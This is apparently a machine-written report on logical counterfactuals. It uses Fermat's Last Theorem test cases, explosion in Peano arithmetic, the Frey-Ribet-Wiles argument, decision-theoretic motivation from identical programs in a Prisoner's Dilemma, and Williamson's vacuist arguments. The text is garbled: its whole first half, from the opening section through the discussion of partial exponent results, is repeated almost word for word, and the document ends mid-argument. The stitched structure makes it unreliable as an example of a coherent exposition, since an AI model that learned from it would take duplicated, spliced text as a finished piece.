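# Logical counterfactuals: criteria other than provability

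## The question and the Fermat test cases

A logical counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were true, B would be true" whose antecedent A contradicts logic or mathematics, such as "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2+2 would still be 4". With an ordinary counterfactual, such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit", one can describe a coherent situation in which the antecedent is true and ask what else is true there. Nobody can describe a coherent situation in which a theorem is false, yet people have firm opinions about what else would be true if one were.

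Logical counterfactuals belong to a wider class that philosophers call counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose antecedent is impossible in any sense. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* gives "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" as a counterpossible that breaks no law of logic, and reserves "counterlogical" for antecedents that classical logic alone rules out. The antecedent "Fermat's theorem is false" falls between the two, since refuting it takes mathematical axioms as well as logic. In this report, "logical counterfactual" includes the mathematical cases too.

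The philosopher Stephen Pollard compared two such conditionals on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. The first is that if Fermat's theorem were false, no argument for it would be sound. The second is that if it were false, Andrew Wiles, who proved it, would deserve eternal fame. Pollard (2006) wrote in *Possible worlds* that people who feel that the first is true and the second is not are naturally dissatisfied with a theory of meaning that gives both the same truth value. The question is whether some formal criterion can reproduce judgements like these. It would have to admit the acceptable conditionals, whose consequents competent people judge would follow, and exclude the spurious ones, which hold only through a formal accident.

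Much of the demand for a criterion comes from decision theory. The code and input of a deterministic program fix a single action, so the sentence "this program takes the other action" is logically false. To choose well, the program must nevertheless evaluate what would happen if it took that other action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A causal calculation treats the opponent's move as independent. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p+1, so defection always has the higher expected payoff. But because the programs are identical, their moves cannot differ. A program that evaluates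 what would follow from each possible output of their shared algorithm compares 2 with 1 and cooperates, though one of the outputs it considers is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating such a hypothesis that was fit for decision theory. They discuss one early attempt, the proof-based agent, which picks its action by searching for proofs of "if I take this action, this outcome results".

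### Why proof alone does not sort them

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms specify how zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof from such axioms is a finite list of sentences ending in the theorem, where each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem Doesn’t Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) describes the same ideal for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and calls it totally impractical unless mathematicians can also start from theorems already proved.

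A theory is consistent if it never proves a sentence together with its negation. Classical logic cannot tolerate an inconsistency because of explosion, the rule that a contradiction proves every sentence. The derivation is short. Given both S and not-S, infer "S or B" from S, whatever B may be; not-S rules out the first half, so B follows. Now take a theory T that refutes A, and suppose A for the sake of argument. Both A and not-A are then available, and from them B follows, and so does not-B. Dropping the supposition again leaves this:

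If T proves ¬A, then for every sentence B, T proves A → B and T proves A → ¬B.

The theory stays consistent, because the contradiction arises only under the supposition that Fermat's theorem is false. But any theory that proves the theorem also proves "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=5", by the same few steps that prove "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=4".

The same problem arises if we use models instead of proofs. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are a model of PA, and PA also has models with extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. A first-order theory proves exactly those sentences that are true in all its models. So if PA proves Fermat's theorem, no model of PA contains a counterexample, even a nonstandard one, and we can't use models of PA to determine what else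 would be true if the theorem were false.

McLarty, in *Fermat’s Last Theorem*, considers it overwhelmingly likely that PA proves the theorem, but the known proof uses objects that PA can only approximate, and nobody has worked out all the approximations. Stronger theories certainly prove it. In September 2026 an Anthropic model finished a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that the proof has 13 million lines and took 11 days. The test cases below assume that PA proves the theorem, because otherwise one could not say that PA licenses every Fermat conditional by explosion.

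By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so showing that PA fails to prove even one sentence shows that PA is consistent. A consistent PA therefore never proves, of any sentence, that the sentence has no proof in PA. So a program that reasons in a consistent PA about its own proof search cannot establish that there is no proof of "I will not take this action". If there were such a proof, PA would also prove every conditional that begins "If I take this action".

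### From a counterexample to an elliptic curve

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in 1637 and said he had a proof. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, reports the consensus that he almost certainly did not have a valid one. Wiles published the first valid proof in 1995, after repairing an error with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

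The proof runs by way of elliptic curves, which are curves with an equation of the form Y² = X³ + AX + B where the cubic on the right has three different roots. Suppose that a, b, c and n are a counterexample. After dividing out common factors, and replacing n by one of its prime factors, one can take a, b and c to have no common factor and n to be a prime of at least 5, since earlier mathematicians had already dealt with third and fourth powers. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey attached to such a solution the curve

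Y² = X(X − aⁿ)(X + bⁿ).

The roots on the right are 0, aⁿ and −bⁿ. Their differences are aⁿ, bⁿ and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. None is zero, so the roots are distinct and the curve is elliptic (a shift of X brings it into the standard form). The differences are also all perfect n-th powers, which makes the curve very peculiar.

Frey suggested that this curve was too peculiar to be modular. Roughly, an elliptic curve is modular if the upper half of the complex plane, with its non-Euclidean geometry, covers the curve in a particular arithmetic pattern. Jean-Pierre Serre sharpened the suggestion and Ken Ribet proved it in 1990. McLarty explains that certain functions called newforms show that such a covering exists, and that each newform has a level. Ribet showed that if the Frey curve had a newform, it could be replaced repeatedly by one of lower level, down to a level where no newform is possible.

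The other half of the argument is the modularity theorem, by which every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles proved it for semistable curves, which include Frey's. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore produce a curve that is both modular and not modular, so no counterexample exists. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work in Lean, the formal proof of 2026 takes the same route, following a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor and including Ribet's level-lowering theorem.

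The half of the chain from Frey to Ribet starts from the assumption that Fermat's theorem is false and ends with the conclusion that some elliptic curve is not modular. It does not use the modularity theorem. Ribet completed it before anyone had proved or refuted Fermat's theorem.

### The six conditionals

Each of the following has the antecedent "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false".

1. Some elliptic curve over the rationals would not be modular. *Accept.*
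2. 2+2=4 would still hold. *Accept.*
3. 2+2=5 would hold. *Reject.*
4. A trivial rewording of Fermat's theorem would be false too. *Accept.*
5. 3³+4³=5³ would hold. *Reject.*
6. An unrelated theorem with a longer proof, such as the classification of finite simple groups, would still hold. *Accept.*

Cases 2, 4 and 5 come from questions in an online discussion of decision theory. The numbering is not standard. By explosion, PA proves all six as conditionals, including the two bad ones, and it also proves each conditional with its consequent negated.

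Case 1 is the best grounded in mathematical practice, because number theorists really did reason this way, and the reasoning led to the proof. Its weakness is that the choice of which theorem to give up is open to dispute. A counterexample to Fermat's theorem would be inconsistent with Ribet's and Wiles's theorems taken together, and the usual verdict gives up Wiles's. Someone could instead keep the modularity theorem and conclude that Ribet had made a mistake. This option has some appeal if the aim is to disturb as little of mathematics as possible, since, in McLarty's account, modularity has rich consequences and Fermat's theorem has few. The usual verdict has in its favour that Ribet's result leads from the antecedent to the consequent. Giving up that result means refusing to draw out what the supposition implies, which seems a poor way to take it seriously, though no rule of classical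 logic forbids it.

Supposing that Fermat's theorem is false seems to leave small sums intact. Understanding what a counterexample would be requires addition and multiplication, so a supposition that overturned 2+2=4 would undermine its own meaning. But the supposition conflicts with the axioms of PA taken together. A proof of the theorem uses only finitely many of them, at least one of which would have to fail, and the supposition doesn't specify which. We assume that the failure does not affect sums as simple as 2+2. Someone who thinks in degrees of belief might put case 2 slightly below certainty. Case 3 is listed separately because explosion yields both 2+2=4 and 2+2=5, so a criterion can pass case 2 and still accept 2+2=5.

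Case 4 is less simple than it looks, because some rewordings are more trivial than others. Fermat wrote that it is impossible to separate a cube into two cubes, or any higher power into two like powers. The modern version uses letters and an equation, and nobody would suppose that one could fail without the other. Allowing fractions in place of whole numbers changes little more, because multiplying through by a common denominator turns a solution in fractions into one in integers. Restricting the exponent to odd primes is a larger change, because proving that version equivalent takes a real theorem, Fermat's own result on fourth powers. Theorem of the Day's *Fermat's Last Theorem* gives a version by the engineer Edward Molina that involves drawing balls from two baskets and putting each ball back. Suppose the first basket holds 3 red balls and 4 green ones, and the second holds 7 balls, of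 which 5 are green. With two draws from each, the chance of two balls of the same colour from the first basket is (3/7)² + (4/7)², which equals (5/7)², the chance of two greens from the second. Fermat's theorem is equivalent to the claim that with three or more draws from each basket, the chance of drawing all one colour from the first never equals the chance of drawing all greens from the second, provided that the baskets hold equally many balls and the first contains both colours. It is unclear whether this counts as a trivial rewording.

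Provable equivalence in PA can't define what counts as a rewording, because PA proves any two of its theorems equivalent. For example, it proves that Fermat's theorem holds if and only if 2+2=4. If supposing Fermat's theorem false also made every provably equivalent statement false, then 2+2=4 would be false too, and the criterion would get case 2 wrong. A criterion that gets cases 2 and 4 both right has to use a finer relation than provable equivalence.

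The sum in case 5 is wrong, since 27 + 64 is 91 and 5³ is 125. Leonhard Euler's attempted proof of 1770, which later mathematicians perfected, also rules out every other counterexample with cubes. Yet if the theorem were false, there would be some counterexample. Timothy Chow, the mathematician who began the exchange in which Pollard took part, wrote in *Possible worlds* (2006) that people in 1990 could vaguely imagine somebody finding one, but he asked which digits would be on the page. He thought the inability to supply them was more than a lack of ingenuity or computing power. mjmurphy, also in *Possible worlds* (2006), replied that one can imagine mathematicians who arrive at a counterexample by a law of reasoning that we consider invalid, but suspected that this was not the sort of world Chow had in mind. It probably is not, because Fermat's theorem is still true in a world where people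 mistakenly accept 3, 4 and 5 as a counterexample.

The same difficulty arises for every choice of numbers, not only 3, 4 and 5, because a finite calculation shows that each one is not a counterexample. Somebody who trusts all these calculations and also supposes that a counterexample exists must therefore reject every candidate that anyone could name. There are several ways to interpret the supposition. It might single out one definite set of numbers and declare the calculation for it wrong, but there is no better reason to choose one set than another. (Nor could there be only one counterexample if multiplication behaved normally, since doubling a, b and c would give another.) Or one can leave the numbers unspecified and spread probability over many candidates, so that 3³+4³=5³ gets almost none. Or the counterexample might be nonstandard, larger than every number one can write down, which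 would be consistent with all the calculations. Since PA proves the theorem, by assumption, this last reading requires giving up part of PA. The verdict on case 5 is the same on all these readings, unless the first happens to pick 3, 4 and 5, but the verdicts differ for a candidate with a million digits that nobody has ever multiplied out.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, mathematicians had proved Fermat's theorem for exponents 3, 4, 5 and 7, so it also sounds right to say that if the theorem were false, the smallest exponent with a solution would be at least 11. But Wiles proved the theorem for every exponent above 2, including 11. If we keep every solved case, no exponent is left for the counterexample, and I see no principled way to choose which cases to keep that doesn't depend on how hard or how recent the proofs were.

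## The question and the Fermat test cases

A logical counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were true, B would be true" whose antecedent A contradicts logic or mathematics. For example, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2+2 would still be 4." With an ordinary counterfactual, such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit", one can describe a coherent situation in which the antecedent holds and ask what else holds there. Nobody can describe a coherent situation in which a theorem is false, yet people have firm opinions about what else would be true if one were.

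Logical counterfactuals belong to a wider class that philosophers call counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose antecedent is impossible in any sense. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* gives the example "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist", whose antecedent breaks no law of logic. The paper reserves "counterlogical" for antecedents that classical logic alone rules out. The failure of Fermat's theorem falls between these two cases, because ruling out that failure takes mathematical axioms as well as logic. In this report, "logical counterfactual" covers the mathematical cases too.

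In *Possible worlds*, posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Stephen Pollard (2006) compared two such conditionals. One is that if Fermat's theorem were false, no argument for it would be sound. The other is that if it were false, Andrew Wiles, who proved it, would deserve eternal fame. Pollard wrote that people who feel that these differ in truth value are naturally dissatisfied with a theory of meaning that treats them alike. The question is whether some formal criterion can reproduce such judgements. It would have to admit the acceptable conditionals, whose consequents competent people judge would follow, and exclude the spurious ones, which hold only through a formal accident.

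Much of the demand for a criterion comes from decision theory. The code and input of a deterministic program fix a single action, so the sentence "this program takes the other action" is logically false. To choose well, the program must still evaluate what would happen if it took that other action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The programs' moves cannot differ, but a causal calculation treats the opponent's move as independent. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p+1, so defection always looks better. A program that evaluates each possible output of the shared algorithm compares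 2 with 1 and cooperates, but one of the two outputs it considers is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating such a hypothesis that was suitable for decision theory. One early attempt they discuss is the proof-based agent, which picks its action by searching for proofs of "if I take this action, this outcome results".

### Why proof alone does not sort them

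Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms fix how zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof from such axioms is a finite list of sentences ending in the theorem, where each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem Doesn’t Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) describes this ideal of proof for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and calls it totally impractical unless mathematicians can also start from theorems they have already proved.

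A theory is consistent if it never proves a sentence together with its negation. Classical logic cannot tolerate an inconsistency because of explosion, the rule that a contradiction proves every sentence. The derivation is short. Given both S and not-S, infer "S or B" from S, whatever B may be; not-S rules out the first half, so B follows. Now take a theory T that refutes A, and suppose A for the sake of argument. Both A and not-A are then available, and from them B follows, and so does not-B. Dropping the supposition again leaves this:

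If T proves ¬A, then for every sentence B, T proves A → B and T proves A → ¬B.

The theory can be consistent, because the contradiction arises only under the supposition that Fermat's theorem is false. But any theory that proves Fermat's theorem also proves "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=5", by the same few steps that prove "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=4".

The same problem arises if we use models instead of proofs. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are a model of PA, and PA also has models with extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. A first-order theory proves exactly those sentences that are true in all its models. So if PA proves Fermat's theorem, no model of PA, including the nonstandard ones, contains a counterexample, and we can't use these models to find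 out what else would be true if the theorem were false.

McLarty, in *Fermat's Last Theorem*, considers it overwhelmingly likely that PA proves the theorem, but the known proof uses objects that PA can only approximate, and nobody has worked out all the approximations. Stronger theories certainly prove it. In September 2026 an Anthropic model finished a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that it took 11 days. The test cases below assume that PA also proves the theorem, because otherwise we could not say that PA licenses every Fermat conditional by explosion.

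By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so showing that PA fails to prove even one sentence shows that PA is consistent. A consistent PA therefore never proves, of any sentence, that the sentence has no proof in PA. So a program that reasons in PA about its own proof search cannot establish that there is no proof of "I will not take this action". If there were such a proof, PA would also prove every conditional of the form "if I take this action, then X".

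### From a counterexample to an elliptic curve

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in 1637 and added that he had a proof. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports the consensus that Fermat almost certainly did not have a valid one. Wiles published the first valid proof in 1995, after repairing an error with Richard Taylor's help.

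The proof runs by way of elliptic curves, which are curves with an equation of the form Y² = X³ + AX + B where the cubic on the right has three different roots. Suppose that a, b, c and n are a counterexample. After dividing out common factors, and replacing n by one of its prime factors, one can take a, b and c to have no common factor and n to be a prime of at least 5, since earlier mathematicians had already dealt with third and fourth powers. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey attached to such a solution the curve

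Y² = X(X − aⁿ)(X + bⁿ).

The right-hand side has roots 0, aⁿ and −bⁿ. Their differences are aⁿ, bⁿ and aⁿ + bⁿ, which equals cⁿ. None of these is zero, so the roots are distinct and the curve is elliptic (a shift of X brings it into the standard form). The differences are also all perfect n-th powers, which makes the curve very unusual.

Frey suggested that his curve was too peculiar to be modular. Roughly, an elliptic curve is modular if the upper half of the complex plane, with its non-Euclidean geometry, covers the curve in a particular arithmetic pattern. Jean-Pierre Serre sharpened the suggestion, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1990. As McLarty explains, certain functions called newforms certify such a covering, and each newform has a level. Ribet showed that if the Frey curve had a newform, one could replace it with a newform of lower level, and repeat this until reaching a level where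 no newform exists.

The other half of the argument is the modularity theorem, by which every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles proved it for semistable curves, which include Frey's. A counterexample would therefore produce a Frey curve that is both modular and not modular, so no counterexample exists. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work in Lean, the formal proof of 2026 takes the same route, following a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor and including Ribet's level-lowering theorem.

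The part of the chain from Frey to Ribet derives "some elliptic curve is not modular" from "Fermat's theorem is false" without using the modularity theorem. Ribet completed this derivation before anyone had proved or refuted Fermat's theorem.

### The six conditionals

Each of the following has the antecedent "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false".

1. Some elliptic curve over the rationals would not be modular. *Accept.*
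2. 2+2=4 would still hold. *Accept.*
3. 2+2=5 would hold. *Reject.*
4. A trivial rewording of Fermat's theorem would be false too. *Accept.*
5. 3³+4³=5³ would hold. *Reject.*
6. An unrelated theorem with a longer proof, such as the classification of finite simple groups, would still hold. *Accept.*

Cases 2, 4 and 5 come from questions in an online discussion of decision theory, and the numbering is not standard. PA proves all six cases as conditionals by explosion, including the two bad ones, and also proves all six with the consequent negated.

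Case 1 has the strongest basis in mathematical practice, because number theorists reasoned this way and the reasoning led to the proof. Its weakness lies in the choice of which theorem to give up. A counterexample to Fermat's theorem could not coexist with both Ribet's theorem and Wiles's, and the verdict gives up Wiles's. Someone could instead keep the modularity theorem and conclude that Ribet had made a mistake. This has some appeal if the aim is to disturb as little of mathematics as possible, since, in McLarty's account, modularity has rich consequences and Fermat's theorem has few. The usual verdict is favoured by the fact that Ribet's result leads from the antecedent to the consequent. Rejecting that result means refusing to draw out what the supposition implies, which seems a poor way to take a supposition seriously, though no rule of classical logic forbids it.

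Small sums such as 2+2=4 seem to hold even on the supposition that Fermat's theorem is false. Understanding what a counterexample to the theorem would be requires addition and multiplication, so a supposition that overturned 2+2=4 would undermine its own subject matter. But the supposition conflicts with the axioms of PA taken together. A proof of the theorem uses only finitely many of them, and at least one of those would have to fail, but the supposition doesn't specify which. People assume that whatever fails has little to do with 2+2. Someone who thinks in degrees of belief might assign case 2 slightly less than certainty. Case 3 must be listed separately because explosion yields both 2+2=4 and 2+2=5, so a criterion can pass case 2 and still accept 2+2=5.

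Case 4 is less simple than it looks, because some rewordings are more trivial than others. Fermat wrote that it is impossible to separate a cube into two cubes, or any higher power into two like powers. The modern version uses letters and an equation, and nobody would suppose that one could fail without the other. Allowing fractions changes little more, because multiplying through by a common denominator turns a solution in fractions into one in integers. If the exponent is restricted to odd primes, proving that the new version is equivalent already takes a real theorem, Fermat's own result on fourth powers. Theorem of the Day's *Fermat's Last Theorem* gives a version by the engineer Edward Molina that uses two baskets of balls. One holds 3 balls of one colour and 4 of another, the other holds 7 balls of which 5 are green, and two balls are drawn from each with replacement. The chance of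 two matching balls from the mixed basket is (3/7)² + (4/7)², which equals (5/7)², the chance of two greens from the other. Fermat's theorem is equivalent to the claim that with three or more draws from each basket, the chance that all the balls from the mixed basket match never equals the chance that all those from the other are green, provided that the baskets hold equally many balls and the mixed one contains both colours. It is unclear whether this counts as a trivial rewording.

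Provable equivalence in PA is too coarse a test for whether one statement rewords another, because PA proves any two of its theorems equivalent. For example, "Fermat's theorem holds if and only if 2+2=4" is itself a theorem. If equivalent statements must be false together, then supposing Fermat's theorem false makes 2+2=4 false too, which gets case 2 wrong. A criterion that gets cases 2 and 4 both right has to use a finer relation than provable equivalence.

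In case 5, the cubes of 3 and 4 add up to 91, while 5³ is 125. A proof that Leonhard Euler published in 1770, and that later mathematicians perfected, rules out any counterexample in cubes. Yet if the theorem were false, there would be some counterexample, and one may ask which. The mathematician Timothy Chow, who began the exchange in which Pollard took part, pressed this point in *Possible worlds* (2006). He wrote that in 1990 people could vaguely imagine somebody finding a counterexample, but asked which digits would be on the page. He thought the inability to supply them was more than a lack of ingenuity or computing power. mjmurphy, also in *Possible worlds* (2006), replied that one can imagine mathematicians who arrive at a counterexample by a law of reasoning that is invalid in the actual world, but suspected that Chow did not have this sort of world in mind. That suspicion is probably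 right, since people who offered 3, 4 and 5 as a counterexample would have made an arithmetic mistake, and Fermat's theorem would still be true in their world.

The same difficulty arises for every other choice of numbers, since a finite calculation shows that each one is not a counterexample. Somebody who trusts all these calculations and also supposes that a counterexample exists must accept that there is one while rejecting every candidate that anyone could name. There are several ways to interpret the supposition. One might suppose that a definite set of numbers is a counterexample and that the calculation for it is wrong, but there is no reason to choose one set over the rest. (Nor could there be only one exception if multiplication behaved normally, since doubling a, b and c in one counterexample gives another.) Or one might spread probability thinly over many candidates, so that 3³+4³=5³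 gets almost none. Or the counterexample might be nonstandard, larger than every number one can write down, which would be consistent with all the calculations. Since PA by assumption proves the theorem, a nonstandard counterexample means giving up part of PA. All these readings reject case 5, unless the definite numbers happen to be 3, 4 and 5. Intuition gives much less guidance about a candidate with a million digits that nobody has multiplied out.

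Partial results raise a related problem. By the middle of the nineteenth century, mathematicians had proved Fermat's theorem for the exponents 3, 4, 5 and 7, so it sounds right to say that if the theorem were false, the smallest exponent with a solution would be at least 11. But Wiles's proof covers 11 and every larger exponent, so keeping every proven case leaves no exponent for the counterexample. It is hard to choose which cases to keep without relying on how difficult or how recent their proofs were.

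Case 6 is on the list because of proof length. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills thousands of journal pages, while Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem fills 129. Nobody thinks that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would make the classification fail. But if we suppose that Fermat's theorem is false, a proof of the theorem plus the two steps of explosion yields any sentence, including the sentence that the classification fails. If the direct proof of the classification is longer than this derivation, a criterion that favours short proofs may well give the wrong answer. The description of the case is open to doubt, however. Page counts are a bad guide to the length of formal proofs: Wiles's 129 pages rest on many earlier results, and Udinmwen reports that the Lean version runs to 13 million lines. Calling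 the two theorems unrelated is also a judgement, since Galois groups, which describe symmetries among the roots of equations, appear throughout Wiles's proof.

### Two other antecedents

A criterion's verdicts also have to depend on the antecedent. PA refutes 0=1 almost immediately, since 1 is the successor of 0 and the axioms say that 0 is not a successor. If 0 were 1, then 2+2 would be 5, because adding 4 to both sides of 0=1 gives 4=5. The consequent rejected in case 3 is therefore acceptable here, and it follows by ordinary addition, without explosion. Multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0=x, so all numbers would be equal. A structure with a single element, serving as both 0 and 1, satisfies every axiom of PA except the one that keeps 0 from being a successor. Other questions about 0=1 are less clear. For example, 1³+1³=1³ would hold, which looks like a counterexample to Fermat's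 theorem, but the theorem covers only positive numbers, and 1 would be 0.

*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) objects to treating all conditionals with impossible antecedents as true, because doing so leaves no way to tell substantive hypotheses from absurd contradictions. The antecedents "Fermat's theorem fails" and "0=1" are convenient for testing this objection, because the conditionals they form with the same consequent, 2+2=5, get opposite verdicts.

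The other antecedent, P=NP, comes from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, as with a sudoku. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) explains that if the two classes were the same, most encryption would be open to attack. (A method can be efficient in the theorist's sense and still too slow to break anything, so the conditional has to be read charitably.) Soares and Fallenstein observe that one can easily imagine Internet cryptography failing if P=NP, and that this counterfactual would seem just as valid after a proof of P≠NP. But given such a proof, every other consequence would be equally derivable from P=NP by explosion. Nobody has yet proved P≠NP. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of an algebraic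 counterpart, VP≠VNP, which does not settle P versus NP itself. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) adds that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P≠NP may not be far off.

The counterfactual should survive such a proof because the argument for it does not depend on whether P=NP. A key is easy to check, so a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check would find keys. A refutation of P=NP would leave each step of this argument intact, just as Wiles's proof left Ribet's intact. It would also make it possible to derive a contradiction from P=NP, and from that contradiction any conclusion at all.

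The logician Harvey Friedman, also in *Possible worlds* (2006), took "Fermat's theorem might be false" to express an epistemic possibility. On this view, a proof changes only what people know. This explains well why the remark was reasonable in 1990 and is not now, but it explains less easily why people still accept case 1. Chow, in a later message, was not convinced by the epistemic answer either. He thought the whole point of possible worlds is to have a small setting in which to derive the consequences of a hypothesis, and that mathematicians who suppose an unproved claim want much the same thing. He found more promise in another suggestion from the exchange, to limit the length or intricacy of deductions from the supposition.

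## Whether there is a distinction to capture

On the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, all six Fermat conditionals are true. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true, that is, those roughly most similar to the actual world. If mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, no possible world contains a counterexample to Fermat's theorem. There is then no world where the theorem fails and B is false, so "If the theorem were false, B would be true" holds whatever B is.

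This is an instance of vacuism, the view that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. If vacuism is correct, it is true both that 2+2 would still be 4 if Fermat's theorem failed (conditional 2) and that 2+2 would be 5 if it failed (conditional 3). A criterion that accepted one and rejected the other would then describe a habit of speakers rather than a difference in truth.

### Williamson's argument from composition

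Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that vacuism does not depend on the details of Stalnaker's or Lewis's theory. His main premise is that the meaning of a counterfactual depends on the meanings of its two halves, where the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In the argument that follows, |A| is that set for a sentence A, W is the set of all possible worlds, ∅ is the empty set, and A □→ B means "if A were true, B would be true".

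1. |A □→ B| = f(|A|, |B|). Some function f takes the worlds where A is true and the worlds where B is true, and returns the worlds where the conditional is true.
2. |A □→ B| = f(|A|, |A| ∩ |B|). The conditional concerns only what would hold if A did, so B's truth or falsity in worlds without A is irrelevant.
3. If |A| = ∅, then |A □→ B| = f(∅, ∅). With an impossible antecedent both inputs are empty, so all such conditionals have the same truth value.
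4. |A □→ A| = W. "If A were true, A would be true" is a trivial truth, even when A is impossible.
5. Therefore f(∅, ∅) = W, and every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true.

The argument is valid, but its persuasiveness depends mostly on using possible worlds to measure meaning. "Fermat's theorem is false" and "0=1" are both true in no possible worlds, so by this measure they are interchangeable as antecedents. Yet "If 0 were 1, 2+2 would be 5" seems right, while "If Fermat's theorem were false, 2+2 would be 5" seems wrong. Anyone who accepts that difference has already rejected the argument's first step.

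Williamson thinks that anyone who denies that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true must give up a principle that ordinary counterfactuals obey. The truth of an ordinary counterfactual doesn't depend on how we describe the things it is about. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so if the Moon would explode if Hesperus did, it would also explode if Phosphorus did. Now suppose 2+2 were 5. Then 2+2 would still be 2+2. Since 2+2 is 4, the principle lets us replace the last "2+2" with "4" and conclude that if 2+2 were 5, 2+2 would be 4. To block this conclusion, one must let a conditional's truth depend on which expression is used for a number. Williamson finds it implausible that conditionals behave this way only when their antecedents are impossible. Criteria based on proofs have to accept this dependence, because a proof system operates on strings of symbols, and "2+2"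 and "4" are different strings.

Lewis gave a separate argument about self-contradictory antecedents. He held that if certain things would be true on some supposition, then so would anything that follows from them logically. On a self-contradictory supposition, the contradiction would be true, and everything follows from a contradiction, so everything would be true. This argument does not apply directly to the Fermat conditionals, because logic alone does not refute "Fermat's theorem is false". It applies if the axioms of PA would also still be true, since those axioms and the falsity of the theorem together imply 2+2=5. One could therefore keep Lewis's principle and reject conditional 3 by denying that all the axioms would still be true.

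Vacuists can also agree that some conditionals with impossible antecedents are worth asserting and others are not, and they might welcome a formal criterion for that. Williamson counts conditional 3, one of his own examples, as true. Critics point out that Wiles could not have shortened his proof by asserting that 2+2 would be 5 if Fermat's theorem were false, and then deducing the theorem from the absurdity. Williamson agrees, but replies that a step in a proof must be an axiom, something already proved, or an evident consequence of earlier steps, so being true is not enough. He also denies that the conditional is uninformative, since someone who doubted the theorem and heard the conditional from a trustworthy source could infer that the theorem is true. Similarly, it would be misleading to remark, in a discussion of English politics, that Thomas Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor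 if he had squared the circle, because listeners would assume that the speaker knew of some political connection.

### The fallible heuristic

Vacuists still have to explain why conditional 3 seems false. Williamson's explanation starts from an example by the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Hobbes tried repeatedly to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. In *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, Nolan considers it true that if Hobbes had succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared. The opposite claim, that they would have cared, sounds false. Williamson says that when he considers this claim, he imagines Hobbes doing geometry in his room, asks himself whether the children would have cared, and answers that they would not. He then rejects the claim without having used the fact that the circle cannot be squared.

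Williamson suggests that people generally assess a conditional by supposing A, judging B under that supposition, and applying the verdict to the whole conditional. This leads to a simple rule that someone who accepts one of "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" should reject the other. The rule is reliable when A is possible, as it usually is in daily life. When A is impossible, both conditionals are true according to the vacuist, and the rule leads people to reject a truth. For conditional 3, we suppose that Fermat's theorem is false, see no reason to revise small sums, accept 2+2=4 and reject 2+2=5. A longer chain of reasoning would have reached 2+2=5 too, but we have already rejected it by then. Williamson compares this to a race between contradictory conclusions that both follow from the supposition, in which we accept whichever emerges first.

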